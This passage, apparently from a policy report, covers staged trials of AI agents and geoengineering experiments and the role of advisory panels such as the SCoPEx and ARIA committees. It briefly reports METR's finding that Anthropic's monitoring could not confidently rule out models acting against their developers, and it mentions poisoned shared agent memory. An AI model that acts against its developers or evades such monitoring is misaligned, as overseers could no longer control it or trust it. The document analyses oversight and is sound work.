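The first date comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* (2026) and Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026), and the later ones come from Mills. A company that tests a hiring agent under Article 60 today needs a plan, an approval and consent. Oddly, these dates mean that a company that simply sells one doesn't have to meet the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027, though data protection and employment law still apply.

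Even where the rules apply, they require a single approval and don't divide testing into stages. A provider must describe the population it will test on, but Article 60 doesn't require it to try 60 people before 10,000. Participants must consent, but that requirement probably doesn't cover other people the agent contacts, such as an applicant's former employer. Actions are also harder to reverse than decisions. An employer can withdraw a rejection letter and reconsider the applicant, but it can't retrieve personal details that the agent has sent to the wrong company.

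### How much a clean stage proves

Suppose a team plans to have an agent write to real businesses in stages of 60, 600 and 10,000 runs, with each run contacting one business. If a stage produces no serious event, such as a fraudulent promise or a leak of private data, the team moves on to the next.

If each run independently has a probability p of a serious event, the probability of getting through n runs without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this falls to 0.05:

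p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

After 60 runs without an event, the upper bound on the event rate is about 5%, because a higher rate would have produced at least one event more than 95% of the time. After 600 such runs, the bound is about 0.5%.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the rate | Events this would still allow in the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 29 in 600 runs |
| 600 | 0.5% | 50 in 10,000 runs |

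The team can pass the second gate with a perfect record and still face up to about 50 serious events at the next stage, because the data still allow a half-percent rate, and half a percent of 10,000 is 50. This is the upper end of what the data allow, not a forecast. The real number may well be zero, but the team can't tell from the data.

The first gate is even weaker. An agent with a true serious-event rate of 1% has about a 55% chance (0.99⁶⁰) of completing 60 runs without a serious event. The second stage would almost certainly catch that agent, since its chance of completing 600 runs without one is only 0.2% (0.99⁶⁰⁰). An agent with a true rate of 0.1% has about an even chance of passing both gates, and would then cause around 10 serious events in the third stage.

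Since the bound is about 3/n, a stage with k times as many runs as the last allows about 3k events, whatever the starting size. A tenfold step allows 30 and a doubling allows six. To lower the figure for 10,000 runs to one, the team would need 30,000 clean runs, three times as many as in the stage it was preparing for. Clean runs alone therefore can't justify a large step when even one event would be unacceptable. The team has to make each event less harmful, through the limits on money, permissions and reversibility, or find other evidence about why the agent behaves as it does.

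The team can also stop early. If it works through the 10,000 runs in order and halts at the first serious event, it should expect about one event, plus any in the runs that finish before somebody notices. At a rate of 0.5%, the first event would come around run 200 on average. If the team needs a day to notice and the agent completes 400 runs a day, the team should expect two more events. AISI needed three days in July 2026, so a team that relies on stopping early should measure its own reaction time before it chooses how fast to run.

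These calculations assume that the team detects every serious event. If it detects only half of them, the bound after 600 clean runs doubles to about 1%, and the third stage could include 100 runs.

It also assumes that the runs are independent, which agents' runs often are not. They may share a memory, a set of instructions or a supplier whose web page contains a trap. Suppose the 600 runs are really 60 groups of ten, with each group sharing a memory. A common approximation for the effective number of independent runs is

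600 / (1 + 9r),

where r is the correlation within a group. If r is 0, the team has 600 independent runs. If r is 0.5, it has about 109, and the upper bound rises from 0.5% to 2.7%. If r is 1, every run in a group turns out the same way, so the second stage has taught the team no more than the first did. Dependence also makes failures arrive together. One poisoned instruction in a shared memory can turn a single mistake into hundreds, and an average rate hides that.

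The first 60 businesses are also likely to be friendly ones that agreed to take part, while the 10,000 will include people who ignore the agent, try to cheat it or complain to a regulator. A lack of problems among the 60 is good evidence about the 10,000 only if the team chose the 60 to resemble them, which is difficult when the team asks for consent, as it should.

Changing the model between stages weakens the inference from one stage to the next the most, because the earlier runs tested a different system. New models come out every few months, so a slow, careful staged trial is quite likely to overlap with a release. Smaller changes matter too. Shapira and colleagues upgraded OpenClaw on February 10, partway through their study, and scheduled tasks that had often failed began to work. An agent has more ways to go wrong once it can act on its own at scheduled times.

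Suppose the team switches to a new model after 600 clean runs and thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the new model's serious-event rate is 2%. Going straight to the third stage would then carry an expected 20 serious events from that possibility alone, and the old model's clean runs don't lower that number. If the rate is 2%, repeating the first stage with the new model would expose the problem about 70% of the time, and 300 runs would expose it more than 99% of the time. Those 300 runs are only 3% of the size of the third stage, so expense isn't a reasonable excuse for skipping them.

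## Independent advisory panels

In solar geoengineering, teams at a stage gate have usually been judged by an advisory panel, which is drawn from outside the research team, reviews the trial and recommends whether it should proceed. The people who set up these panels nearly always call them independent. That label means little without details, because a panel can be independent in some ways but not in others.

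### The parts of independence

Six questions cover most of what people mean by the word:

- Appointment and pay: who chooses the members, who can remove them, and does their fee depend on what they recommend?
- Timing: does the panel start before the team has settled its design, site and schedule?
- Power: does the panel advise somebody else, or can it veto the trial itself?
- Access: do members see the underlying records, or only the documents the team sends them?
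- Publication: who must publish the advice, by when, and who may cut parts of it?
- Speech: may members criticize a decision in public and keep their places?

Paying members seldom decides whether a panel is independent, though it attracts the most suspicion. An organizer who picks eight sympathetic volunteers gets a less independent panel than one who pays eight critics. Consulting the panel too late or giving it too little access often does more damage and is easier to overlook. Members can't object to something they haven't seen, and their objections are far more disruptive for everyone once the design is finished than when it is still a sketch.

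The panel for SPICE, the British balloon-and-hose test, had strengths but met too late, after the team had designed the test. *Solar radiation management* (Jinnah and Dove, 2025) describes its members as several academics, from both the natural and social sciences, and a representative of a nongovernmental organization. The panel could only advise, but it advised the research councils that controlled the funding.

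### SCoPEx and its committee

Researchers at Harvard University proposed SCoPEx, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, in 2014. A balloon would carry a 600 kg payload fitted with propellers to about 20 km, where the payload would release a few kilograms of calcium carbonate (the main ingredient of chalk) and possibly other materials. Instruments would then record how the particles changed the chemistry of the air, and scientists would use the results to improve models of the stratosphere.

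The SCoPEx team openly called its project a solar geoengineering experiment. According to Talati, who served on the project's advisory committee, no research team had done so before, and this was why Harvard set up the outside committee in 2019. The committee was to advise Harvard's vice provost for research and the team on whether SCoPEx could proceed, and under what conditions. DSG's *Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) Advisory Committee Final Report* lists the subjects Harvard asked about: the quality and importance of the science, the risks, how well the team was managing them, and what kind of engagement with outsiders the experiment needed.

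The SCoPEx Advisory Committee had no earlier example to copy, so it wrote its own framework with four reviews. These covered finances (including conflicts of interest like those that had troubled SPICE), technical and scientific merit, legal compliance, and engagement with society. Harvard's mandate left open whether the experiment should happen at all. But in its launch letter the committee described its goal as ensuring that the project "is undertaken in a transparent, responsible, and legitimate manner," wording that suggests the project would go ahead.

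### The 2021 flight in Sweden

The balloon platform was new, so the team wanted to fly it once without particles. The flight would start from the Esrange space center near Kiruna, in northern Sweden, in June 2021, and would test the winch, propellers, power, navigation and communications. The balloon would carry no equipment for releasing anything. The Keutsch Group, the Harvard laboratory behind SCoPEx, called this a rather standard flight and noted that more than 300 stratospheric balloons had flown in 2019. The team chose Sweden partly because an American company had canceled an earlier agreement and no other US operator could offer an early-summer launch with a landing on solid ground.

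The team also promised not to fly without a formal recommendation from the committee, and asked for an answer by February 15, 2021. This promise gave the advisory committee something close to a veto over the flight, as long as the team kept it.

The committee was still deliberating on March 7, according to *Comment on a planned technical balloon test flight for the Harvard University* (2021) by the Swedish Space Corporation (SSC), the state-owned company that runs Esrange. By then the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people, had demanded that the flight be called off. *Dimming the midnight sun* (2023), a study of the dispute, reports that two campaigning organizations, the Indigenous Environmental Network and the ETC Group, alerted the Council in February. The Council had not heard about the flight from Harvard, the committee or SSC.

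The Council's main objection was to developing the technology, but its letter also criticized the committee. Almost all the members were US citizens or residents, and nobody had consulted the Saami or Swedish society. The committee's draft plan for public engagement stated that a research project should not have to answer questions about moral hazard or about how later use would be governed. Under that rule, even an excellent consultation in Kiruna could have had no place for the Council's main objection.

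David Keith disputed part of this. In *SEAS Researchers Postpone Test Flight for Controversial Geoengineering Project To Block Sun* (Kahn and Levien, 2021), he said the team had consulted Swedish researchers and the government, and had offered to talk to the Council once it raised concerns. The Council declined. Its vice president, Åsa Larsson Blind, explained that others would treat a dialogue as a negotiation, as if the tests could go ahead after a few adjustments.

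On March 31, SSC announced that it would not conduct the flight. The committee recommended suspending any equipment flights until it could make a final recommendation based on "a robust and inclusive public engagement in Sweden" (quoted in Fountain and Flavelle, 2021). The researchers accepted this. AFP's *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021) reports that the committee expected a delay until 2022.

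It is hard to say who stopped the flight. SSC said its decision resulted from talks with experts and other interested groups and was made in agreement with Harvard. SSC could have refused to launch even if the committee had approved, and the committee's recommendation and the team's promise would have kept the balloon on the ground even if SSC had been willing. But both acted after the Council's letter, and neither had told the Council about the flight beforehand.

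The engagement in Sweden never took place. The Council later collected signatures from more than 30 Indigenous organizations for a letter asking Harvard to end SCoPEx. In August 2023, the team told the committee that it had suspended work. Frank Keutsch, the principal investigator, announced on March 18, 2024, that he was no longer pursuing the experiment, and told Scientific American that it was "time to focus on other innovative research avenues." Harvard vice provosts Shaw and Stock wrote in *An Update on SCoPEx* that they expected the platform to be used for stratospheric research unrelated to geoengineering.

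The committee closed the same day. In its final statement, it advised Harvard to set clear criteria and decision points for any later launch. It also wanted researchers to consult the local community before any flight of the platform, with or without particles. Lockley (2024) forwarded the statement to a mailing list in *Final Report from the SCoPEx Advisory Committee*.

### What the members think went wrong

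Several members who have written about the committee agree that it started too late. The team had been working on SCoPEx for about five years when Harvard appointed the committee. Louise Bedsworth, who chaired it for a time, writes in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* that it looked like an afterthought to outsiders, and that some accused Harvard of creating it just to justify the project. Its members could not influence choices the team had already made. Talati (2024), in *Brief Reflections on the SCoPEx Advisory Committee and Implications for Research Governance*, adds that Harvard had intended the committee for an experiment in the United States. This partly explains why nearly all its members were from the United States, but not why nobody changed the membership when the flight moved to Saami land.

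Bedsworth says the committee and the researchers also struggled over which of them should lead the engagement. She wants future teams to include social scientists with as much influence as the engineers, because a committee's advice achieves little if nobody on the team knows how to act on it. Sikina Jinnah, a political scientist who co-chaired the committee from 2022, told UC Santa Cruz that she and some other members would have needed more work on engagement before recommending going ahead. The committee's guidelines advise teams to begin engagement early and not to assume what a community will worry about.

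Jinnah, Talati and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* that standardized or centralized oversight, set up in advance, would reduce these tensions. According to a summary from UC Santa Cruz, the members want a public body with the power to enforce its decisions, advised by a board drawn from several interest groups. The United Nations Environment Assembly would lead internationally, universities and funders would enforce research standards, and privately funded projects would face a rigorous scientific review.

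The members are assessing their own work, and most would like it to have been worth doing, but their criticism is specific and doesn't flatter them. They are probably right about timing, because a committee appointed in 2014 could have asked where the balloon might fly and who lived there before anyone signed an agreement with SSC. It might also have learned about earlier opposition. Tom Goldtooth of the Indigenous Environmental Network said in 2021 that he had contacted Yaqui leaders near Tucson, Arizona, when the SCoPEx team was considering a flight there some years earlier, and that they were appalled.

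### Did the committee work?

Shaw and Stock called the committee's work a valuable model for later experiments. On this reading, the committee succeeded because it withheld approval for a flight that lacked proper engagement, the researchers complied, and later projects can use its framework.

Others see SCoPEx as evidence that oversight of this kind stifles small experiments. A balloon flight that would have released nothing never took place, and the project ended three years later. MIT Technology Review's *Why new proposals to restrict geoengineering are misguided* (2024) similarly argues that burdensome rules discourage responsible researchers, while bad actors work out of sight. Gernot Wagner, a climate economist who used to run Harvard's solar geoengineering program, told Temple in *Harvard has halted its long-planned atmospheric geoengineering experiment* that when responsible researchers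 give up, they leave "ample room for irresponsible actors."

Opponents of the technology also think the committee failed, but for the opposite reason. Geoengineering Monitor's *Widespread opposition to solar geoengineering halts test flight* presents the risks as ones that consultation cannot resolve. If that is right, approving the flight would have been wrong even after a better consultation.

Talati rejects the claim, which she has heard from both camps, that SCoPEx proves nobody can govern early, small-scale experiments. The evidence for the claim is thin because it comes from one committee, which started five years late, had members picked for another country, and never carried out the consultation it had asked for. It is also unclear whether the committee ended the project. Work was suspended more than two years after the flight was canceled, and Keutsch said it was because he wanted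 to do other research.

The committee was only partly successful, however. It held back a flight only after the people it had overlooked learned of the flight from someone else. Starting earlier would have fixed that, but it wouldn't have changed the Council's answer, because the Council opposed such tests anywhere. A committee can find out who objects and why, and report this honestly, but it can't turn a refusal in principle into consent. Somebody therefore has to decide whether to go ahead despite the refusal, and should say openly that they are making that decision.

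### How ARIA built its committee

ARIA set up its Oversight Committee before it had chosen any projects. The members first met on August 29, 2024, two weeks before the program launched. About half were in place early enough to advise on which teams to fund. Starting early avoids the worst fault of the SCoPEx committee, but it also means that members who helped choose the projects now judge the resulting experiments.

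ARIA chose the first members after they had met its chief executive and the program's director, and appointed them for the program's full five years. The committee recommends later members and ARIA approves them. Under ARIA's rules of August 2025, members receive £575 a day for about one day a month, whatever they recommend. That is about £6,900 a year each, or £276,000 for eight members over five years, which is half a percent of the program's budget. Members are unlikely to risk their reputations for that amount, but 12 days a year is not much time to follow 22 research teams and five outdoor experiments.

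ARIA publishes the members' conflicts of interest. The University of Leeds, where co-chair Piers Forster works, receives money from the program, though he took no part in the bids or the funding decisions. A colleague of Talati's works on one of the funded projects, and she will not help oversee that project. Jessica Seddon, the other co-chair, declares no conflict, but she helped ARIA design the oversight system. Few people know this field well, and some members have helped oversee earlier projects. Talati co-chaired the SCoPEx committee, and Jack Stilgoe, another member, worked on the SPICE stage gate.

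*A note on the announcement of Exploring Climate Cooling R&D Creators* (2025), by ARIA's Exploring Climate Cooling Oversight Committee, says that the members "do not exist to legitimise this programme" and had no power to prevent or withdraw funding. The rules of August 2025 give the committee slightly more power. It can refuse an experiment the first time a team asks, and the team must then revise its plans and ask again. The second time, the committee can only recommend a refusal. ARIA's current account, *Programme oversight + governance*, mentions only recommendations.

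Committee members may comment publicly on any decision. ARIA promises to publish the committee's letter and the chief executive's reply before an experiment begins, and to explain any decision that departs from the committee's advice. Other records are harder for outsiders to get because Parliament exempted ARIA from freedom of information requests, which ARIA says was to spare its small staff the work. Outsiders can still request environmental information under a separate law. One such request produced ARIA (2025), a set of documents that includes the briefing for the committee's first meeting. The briefing shows that the committee's working procedures went to the chief executive for approval, so the committee did not fully control how it would work.

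### The Arctic sea-ice decision

The committee's first case was the Arctic sea-ice project. Real Ice and Arctic Reflections planned to work near Cambridge Bay and Qikiqtarjuaq in Nunavut, Canada, from January to summer 2026. The Centre for Climate Repair at the University of Cambridge was their partner. The funding applications date from November 14, 2025, and the committee answered on December 9.

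The teams already had a good deal of local paperwork. For Real Ice, the committee reviewed documents including a research license renewal, a screening decision from the Nunavut Impact Review Board, and a letter of support from the local hunters' and trappers' organization, to which Real Ice had presented its plans in the winter of 2023. For Arctic Reflections, the list of documents includes an application to the review board but no decision, so that permission may still have been pending.

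ARIA's Exploring Climate Cooling Oversight Committee (2025) recommended approval on two conditions. ARIA had to confirm that the teams had followed all relevant laws and permits, including those on Indigenous rights, and the teams had to keep engaging respectfully with the communities. The committee did not check legal compliance itself. It relied on documents and a conversation with the teams, and trusted that nothing important was missing.

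Most of the letter concerns consent from Inuit beyond the two sites, which the permits did not cover. The members accepted that the experiments were small and that local bodies had approved similar work before. But they quoted the partners' mission statements, in which Real Ice wants to "prove and scale" ways of restoring sea ice and the Cambridge center works on projects that could be "rolled out at scale within the next 5-10 years." Since use on that scale could affect Inuit far from the sites, the committee wanted ARIA to do its best to obtain consent from two larger organizations, the Inuit Circumpolar Council (ICC) and Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami (ITK), the national body for Inuit in Canada. Until then, ARIA and the researchers had contacted people connected with the ICC and ITK only by email and in informal conversations. If the two organizations had not consented by the start date, the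 committee added, ARIA could consider postponing.

The SCoPEx committee's draft plan had excluded this question. ARIA's rules helped because they list the "broader societal ramifications" of an experiment among the committee's criteria. By then the committee also included Elena Kavanagh, a scholar of Indigenous rights.

Ilan Gur, ARIA's chief executive, replied on December 18 in ARIA's *Re-thickening Arctic Sea Ice (RASi) outdoor experiment series* (2025), approving the funding with conditions. The table compares those conditions with the advice.

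| The committee's advice | The chief executive's decision |
|---|---|
| ARIA confirms that the teams have followed laws, permits and Indigenous rights | An independent assessment must confirm this; if it finds a shortfall, the program team reviews the experiments |
| ARIA makes its best effort to obtain consent from ICC and ITK | Staff make their "very best efforts" to consult both before the start, and build consent over time |
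| ARIA could postpone if that consent is not forthcoming | Not mentioned |
| The teams write down how they obtain consent, handle dissent and share benefits | Required before the start |
| The teams acknowledge the wider context in their publicity | Encouraged, but not a condition |

Gur asked for more than the committee had on the legal check. He wanted an outside assessment, which is better than ARIA's own word. But a failed assessment would lead only to a review by the program team, and he didn't promise to stop the work. He asked for less than the committee had on ICC and ITK. He had looked at the evidence and was satisfied that Cambridge Bay and Qikiqtarjuaq had given free, prior and informed consent.

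That position is defensible, because the two communities had agreed to a small experiment on their own ice, and requiring consent from ICC would have let an international organization overrule them. Gur's silence about postponement is harder to defend. The committee had only suggested that ARIA consider it, so when the experiment went ahead, ARIA could say that his decision didn't depart from the advice. But it was the only suggestion that would have required much of ARIA, and a sentence explaining why he didn't take it up would have been enough.

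### Advice without a veto

There is a decent case for leaving the final decision with ARIA. Its chief executive answers to Parliament, while the committee has no clear line of accountability. If the committee had a veto, seven or eight experts whom ARIA selected could block publicly funded research, and voters could not remove them. A veto may also make members timid, because people who can only advise have less reason to soften a criticism for fear of stopping a project.

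But public criticism is a weaker substitute for a veto than it sounds, because it works only if the members are willing to embarrass the agency that appointed them, people are paying attention, and there is time to react. ARIA sets no minimum interval between publishing the letters and starting an experiment. Gur ruled on the Arctic case a week before Christmas, and the work was due to begin in January. That left little time for anyone in Nunavut to object, or for ARIA to win over two organizations it had barely approached.

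The first case doesn't show whether the design works, because the committee said yes. The design will be tested when the committee says no and the chief executive wants to go ahead. Until then, the committee's power to refuse at the first request looks like the best feature of the August 2025 rules, and it would be a pity if ARIA has dropped it. This power gives the committee time without giving it the final decision. It also makes an override visible, because the agency has to approve something its own advisers have already rejected.

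### METR's reviews of Anthropic

AI companies have nothing quite like these committees for individual trials. The nearest equivalent is an outside organization that a company allows to examine its records. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which studies what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are, published several reviews of Anthropic in the fall of 2026.

METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 20, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," and was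 not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

The reasons for this verdict matter as much as the verdict itself. If the risk is low because the safeguards are good, the conclusion may still hold for the next model, but if it is low because current models are limited, the conclusion will no longer hold as they improve. A panel that could only answer yes or no could not have reported this difference.

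METR saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the published version, and these examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers can't examine the examples, but they know how the examples affected METR's view. Any reviewer who works under confidentiality should be free to tell the public at least whether the withheld evidence made their assessment more or less favorable.

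The redactions in a second review went further. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, METR used internal data to estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving. METR found that they were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

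Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a recipe for faster AI research would be valuable to a competitor, but a company could give the same reason for withholding nearly anything embarrassing. Readers have to trust METR's summary, and METR has to accept Anthropic's judgment about what is too dangerous to publish. It would help to let a third party decide disputed redactions, though finding one that both sides trust might not be easy.

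Five days after the second review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It attributed this to its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not to what it had observed from current ones. The review may or may not have influenced the decision.

The table sets METR's work on Anthropic beside the two geoengineering committees.

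| Part | SCoPEx committee | ARIA's committee | METR on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Harvard set it up | ARIA chose the first members and pays them all | Separate organization; Anthropic grants access |
| Timing | Five years after the proposal | Half the members in place before ARIA chose projects | Alongside or after the work it reviewed |
| Power | Advice, plus the team's promise not to fly without approval | Advice; a first refusal under the 2025 rules | Advice |
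| Access | Material from the team | Documents and a conversation with the teams | Internal data and withheld examples |
| Publication | Its own final report | Letter and reply before the experiment | Its own reviews, with redactions |
| Speech | Members have criticized the process in print | Members may comment on any decision | Publishes criticism of the company |

METR had better access than either committee, and no company owns it. It is weakest on timing and power, because these reviews assessed a company's risk and rate of progress, and nobody had asked METR whether a particular trial should go ahead.

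### After the AI Security Institute's incident

After the incident in July 2026, the AI Security Institute, which normally reviews other organizations' models, announced that it intended to have METR conduct an independent review of the institute. It said that it and METR were still working out the scope.

Neither organization appears to have published a result by early December. There may still be a review, since such work takes months and may involve security details, but AISI gave no deadline and did not commit to publishing. A review limited to the 122 runs would show whether AISI described the incident correctly. A more useful one would also cover who approved open internet access, what they knew about the newest models, and whether the failure to reconsider was a single oversight or a habit.

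Even a very good review would have come too late to stop the test.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers depend heavily on staff who know where to look and are willing to explain what they find. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 is therefore relevant to the independence of advisory panels, although none of the three sat on one.

OpenAI announced on October 9 that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust." The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

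The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three also said they feared that the company's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't easily tell which account is right, and both may be partly true. A researcher with a duty to talk to a reviewer can still send something through the wrong channel, and a company enforcing a real rule can still frighten people who have broken none. Either way, the remaining staff now have reason to hesitate before answering a reviewer's questions, and the reviewer might never learn what they held back.

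A written agreement made before a review starts would remove much of the doubt. It could list what staff may share with the reviewer, name someone to settle unclear cases quickly, and protect anyone who stays within its terms. ARIA has confirmed in writing that its committee members are free to comment, but they are outsiders. Employees need this protection more because they could lose their salaries.

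### Who could have stopped a trial beforehand?

None of these panels and reviewers had lasting legal power to stop a trial. The SCoPEx committee came closest, because of the team's promise. Under the August 2025 rules, ARIA's committee could send a proposal back once. METR could not have stopped anything at Anthropic or AISI, and neither could the three researchers at OpenAI, as far as their public accounts show. The Zurich ethics committee could only advise on the Reddit experiment.

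The power to stop geoengineering trials mostly lay with those who controlled something the researchers needed. SSC had the launch site in Sweden, and the city of Alameda owned the pier where the sprayer stood. The research councils controlled the funding for SPICE, ARIA's chief executive controlled it for the sea-ice work, and Nunavut's authorities issued the research license. An advisory panel with no veto can still have great influence when one of these parties takes its advice seriously, because the advice gives them a reason to refuse and makes the refusal easier to defend. SSC, for example, was waiting for the SCoPEx committee's view before deciding.

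AISI's test in July 2026 did not need a launch site, a pier or a license. As far as the published account shows, only AISI staff could have stopped it beforehand, and nobody outside AISI was responsible for asking whether the test should still have open internet access.

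## Moratoria, bans and permits

No rule required anyone outside the AI Security Institute to approve its July test. Governments can create such a rule for a whole class of activity by suspending it, banning it or requiring a permit. Solar geoengineering has attracted all three, and people tend to call each of them a moratorium, so they often disagree about what is already prohibited.

### What each restriction stops

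A moratorium suspends an activity until certain conditions are met. A moratorium on deployment suspends only full-scale use, so researchers can keep building and testing. A moratorium on trials also stops outdoor experiments but still allows computer modeling and laboratory work. A moratorium on development also stops engineering work, usually by cutting off funding and patents. A permanent ban has no such conditions and lasts until lawmakers repeal it. A permit system prohibits the activity by default but lets a named authority approve exceptions, one applicant at a time.

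| Restriction | Indoor engineering | Small outdoor trial | Full-scale use | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on deployment | Allowed | Allowed | Suspended | When its conditions hold |
| Moratorium on trials | Allowed | Suspended | Normally suspended too | When its conditions hold |
| Moratorium on development | Suspended | Suspended | Suspended | When its conditions hold |
| Permanent ban on outdoor releases | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Only by repeal |
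| Permit system | Allowed | Depends on the threshold | Only with a permit | An authority decides each case |

The conditions for lifting a moratorium matter as much as its scope. If nobody could ever satisfy them, the moratorium is a permanent ban in practice. If the only condition is that six months pass, a company can simply wait without changing anything.

### The biodiversity convention's 2010 decision

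The Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) is a United Nations treaty to which nearly every country belongs, though the United States never ratified it. In October 2010 its members adopted decision X/33. Campaigners cite one paragraph of it, 8(w), as a worldwide moratorium on geoengineering. The full wording, which appears in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, is more qualified than that. It has four working parts:

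- Force: the decision "invites" governments, according to their own circumstances and priorities, "to consider the guidance below."
- Scope: governments should ensure that no climate-related geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place. A footnote provisionally limits the term to technologies that deliberately reduce sunlight or store more carbon "on a large scale."
- Condition: the restriction applies while the world lacks effective global controls, and until there is an adequate scientific basis for the activity and proper consideration of its environmental and social risks.
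- Exemption: small scientific studies may go ahead "in a controlled setting" if they are necessary for gathering specific data and follow a thorough assessment of their environmental impact. They must also respect Article 3 of the treaty, which makes countries responsible for damage their activities do beyond their borders.

The decision suspends large-scale activity but allows small studies, and the word "until" makes it a moratorium in form. In *Reflecting on Solar Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, an observer's account of the convention's 2024 meeting, Hassan (2024) also interprets the decision as discouraging large-scale geoengineering.

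The decision isn't legally binding. Paragraph 8 opens with "invites," and a government can decline an invitation to consider guidance. People who quote only 8(w) leave out that word and show just the stronger verb "ensure." HOME Alliance (2026), a coalition against geoengineering, implicitly concedes that the decision isn't binding by calling it a "de facto moratorium" in a briefing for the November 2026 climate talks. That description is fair, since a government that ignores guidance it has repeatedly endorsed will at least be expected to explain why.

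The convention's members have never claimed that 8(w) does more than this. In their 2012 decision, published as the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Climate-related geoengineering*, they reaffirmed 8(w) and noted that no geoengineering method met basic criteria for effectiveness, safety and affordability. They also noted that precaution and customary international law would still form "an incomplete basis for global regulation," and that countries did not agree on where global controls should be placed. They invited one another to report what they had done to follow 8(w), but a later decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *climate related geoengineering*, records that very few did. It also notes a need for more research into the effects on biodiversity, which suggests that the members did not see 8(w) as a moratorium on research.

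### Do the UK's trials breach it?

The summary of ETC Group's *ARIA* (2026) describes ARIA's five outdoor experiments as "in direct contravention of agreed international moratoria and norms." Further down, the paper claims only that the UK "appears" to contravene a moratorium on solar geoengineering *research*.

The 2010 decision does not impose a moratorium on research. Computer modeling and laboratory work can't affect biodiversity, and most small outdoor tests fall outside the footnote because they don't reduce sunlight on a large scale. Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt (2019), uses the word "moratorium" but concluded that the decision generally does not cover the smallest experiments. ARIA's mineral samples will stay in a container, and its largest planned experiment would thicken at most one square kilometer of sea ice.

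The sea-ice work may also fall outside the footnote on a rather pedantic reading, because the footnote concerns sunlight *received* at a surface, and thicker ice reflects more sunlight without reducing how much arrives. The 2012 decision listed broader definitions that would include the ice, such as intervening directly in the Earth's energy balance to reduce global warming. This loophole is a weak basis for exempting the work, but it shows how provisional the wording is.

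An experiment that did count as geoengineering would need the exemption, and the hard part is showing that it takes place in a "controlled setting," which the decision doesn't define. The more sensible reading is that a known quantity is released in a known place and people measure what happens. If the phrase meant a laboratory or a closed tank, no outdoor test would qualify, and the exemption would have almost no effect, because a study in a closed tank wouldn't have needed one. That narrower reading also fits poorly with the convention's 2008 decision on ocean fertilization, which exempted small studies in coastal waters and with which 8(w) is meant to be consistent.

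Whether a trial meets the other conditions depends on the trial. ARIA requires an environmental assessment before it approves an experiment, so an experiment that follows ARIA's process should also satisfy the convention. An experiment with no assessment, or a poor one, would not satisfy it.

The ETC Group's claim of a breach, as stated, is therefore wrong. Its earlier statement, ETC Group (2024), makes a better point. It notes that the convention's 2024 meeting reaffirmed the 2010 decision in a paragraph about coral bleaching, which the group reads as a warning to people who want to brighten clouds over reefs. The members reaffirmed the exemption too, but "large scale" has no numerical threshold, so a program that grows step by step could outgrow the exemption without anyone noticing. A government that wants to rely on the exemption should say in advance how large it thinks an exempt program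 can be.

### What the convention's 2026 meeting decided

The members met again in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. They appear to have left the 2010 decision as it was.

Campaigners had hoped for a stronger precautionary approach to geoengineering, but Fernández Pradel (2025), in *CBD*, reported from a preparatory meeting that governments did not take up proposals to reinforce it, beyond recalling earlier decisions in the draft's preamble. A draft from the Convention on Biological Diversity recalls the decisions of 2010 and 2024, among several others. Recalling a decision is weaker than reaffirming it, and much weaker than requesting that governments implement it, as the 2024 meeting did.

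COP17 probably didn't strengthen the existing moratorium on geoengineering. Countries approved all the major texts on the last day, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). The official press release, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), describes nearly 50 decisions and doesn't mention geoengineering, though it may have omitted a relevant decision. HOME Alliance's briefing, published eight days after the meeting closed, asked governments only to uphold the existing moratorium, and the coalition would presumably have mentioned a stronger one if it had just won it.

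### The Non-Use Agreement

In 2022, Frank Biermann of Utrecht University and colleagues proposed that governments go much further and join an International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering. The name is a little misleading, since only one of the agreement's five promises is about use. Governments would promise not to deploy the technology, fund its development, grant patents on it or allow outdoor experiments on their territory, and to oppose its acceptance as a policy option in international bodies. Ordinary climate research could continue.

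The newest defense of this position is an article led by Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, a legal scholar, and summarized in University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026). Combined with one premise from Biermann's group about institutions, the case runs as follows:

1. Full-scale use could do serious harm across borders, for example by shifting rainfall in ways that models can't reliably predict, and would leave later generations dependent on it.
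2. International law requires precaution, which means restraining such an activity until evidence shows that its risks are acceptable.
3. Small trials can't supply that evidence. Only full-scale use would show what the technology does to the climate and to ecosystems.
4. Using it at full scale to collect the evidence would impose the very risks in question.
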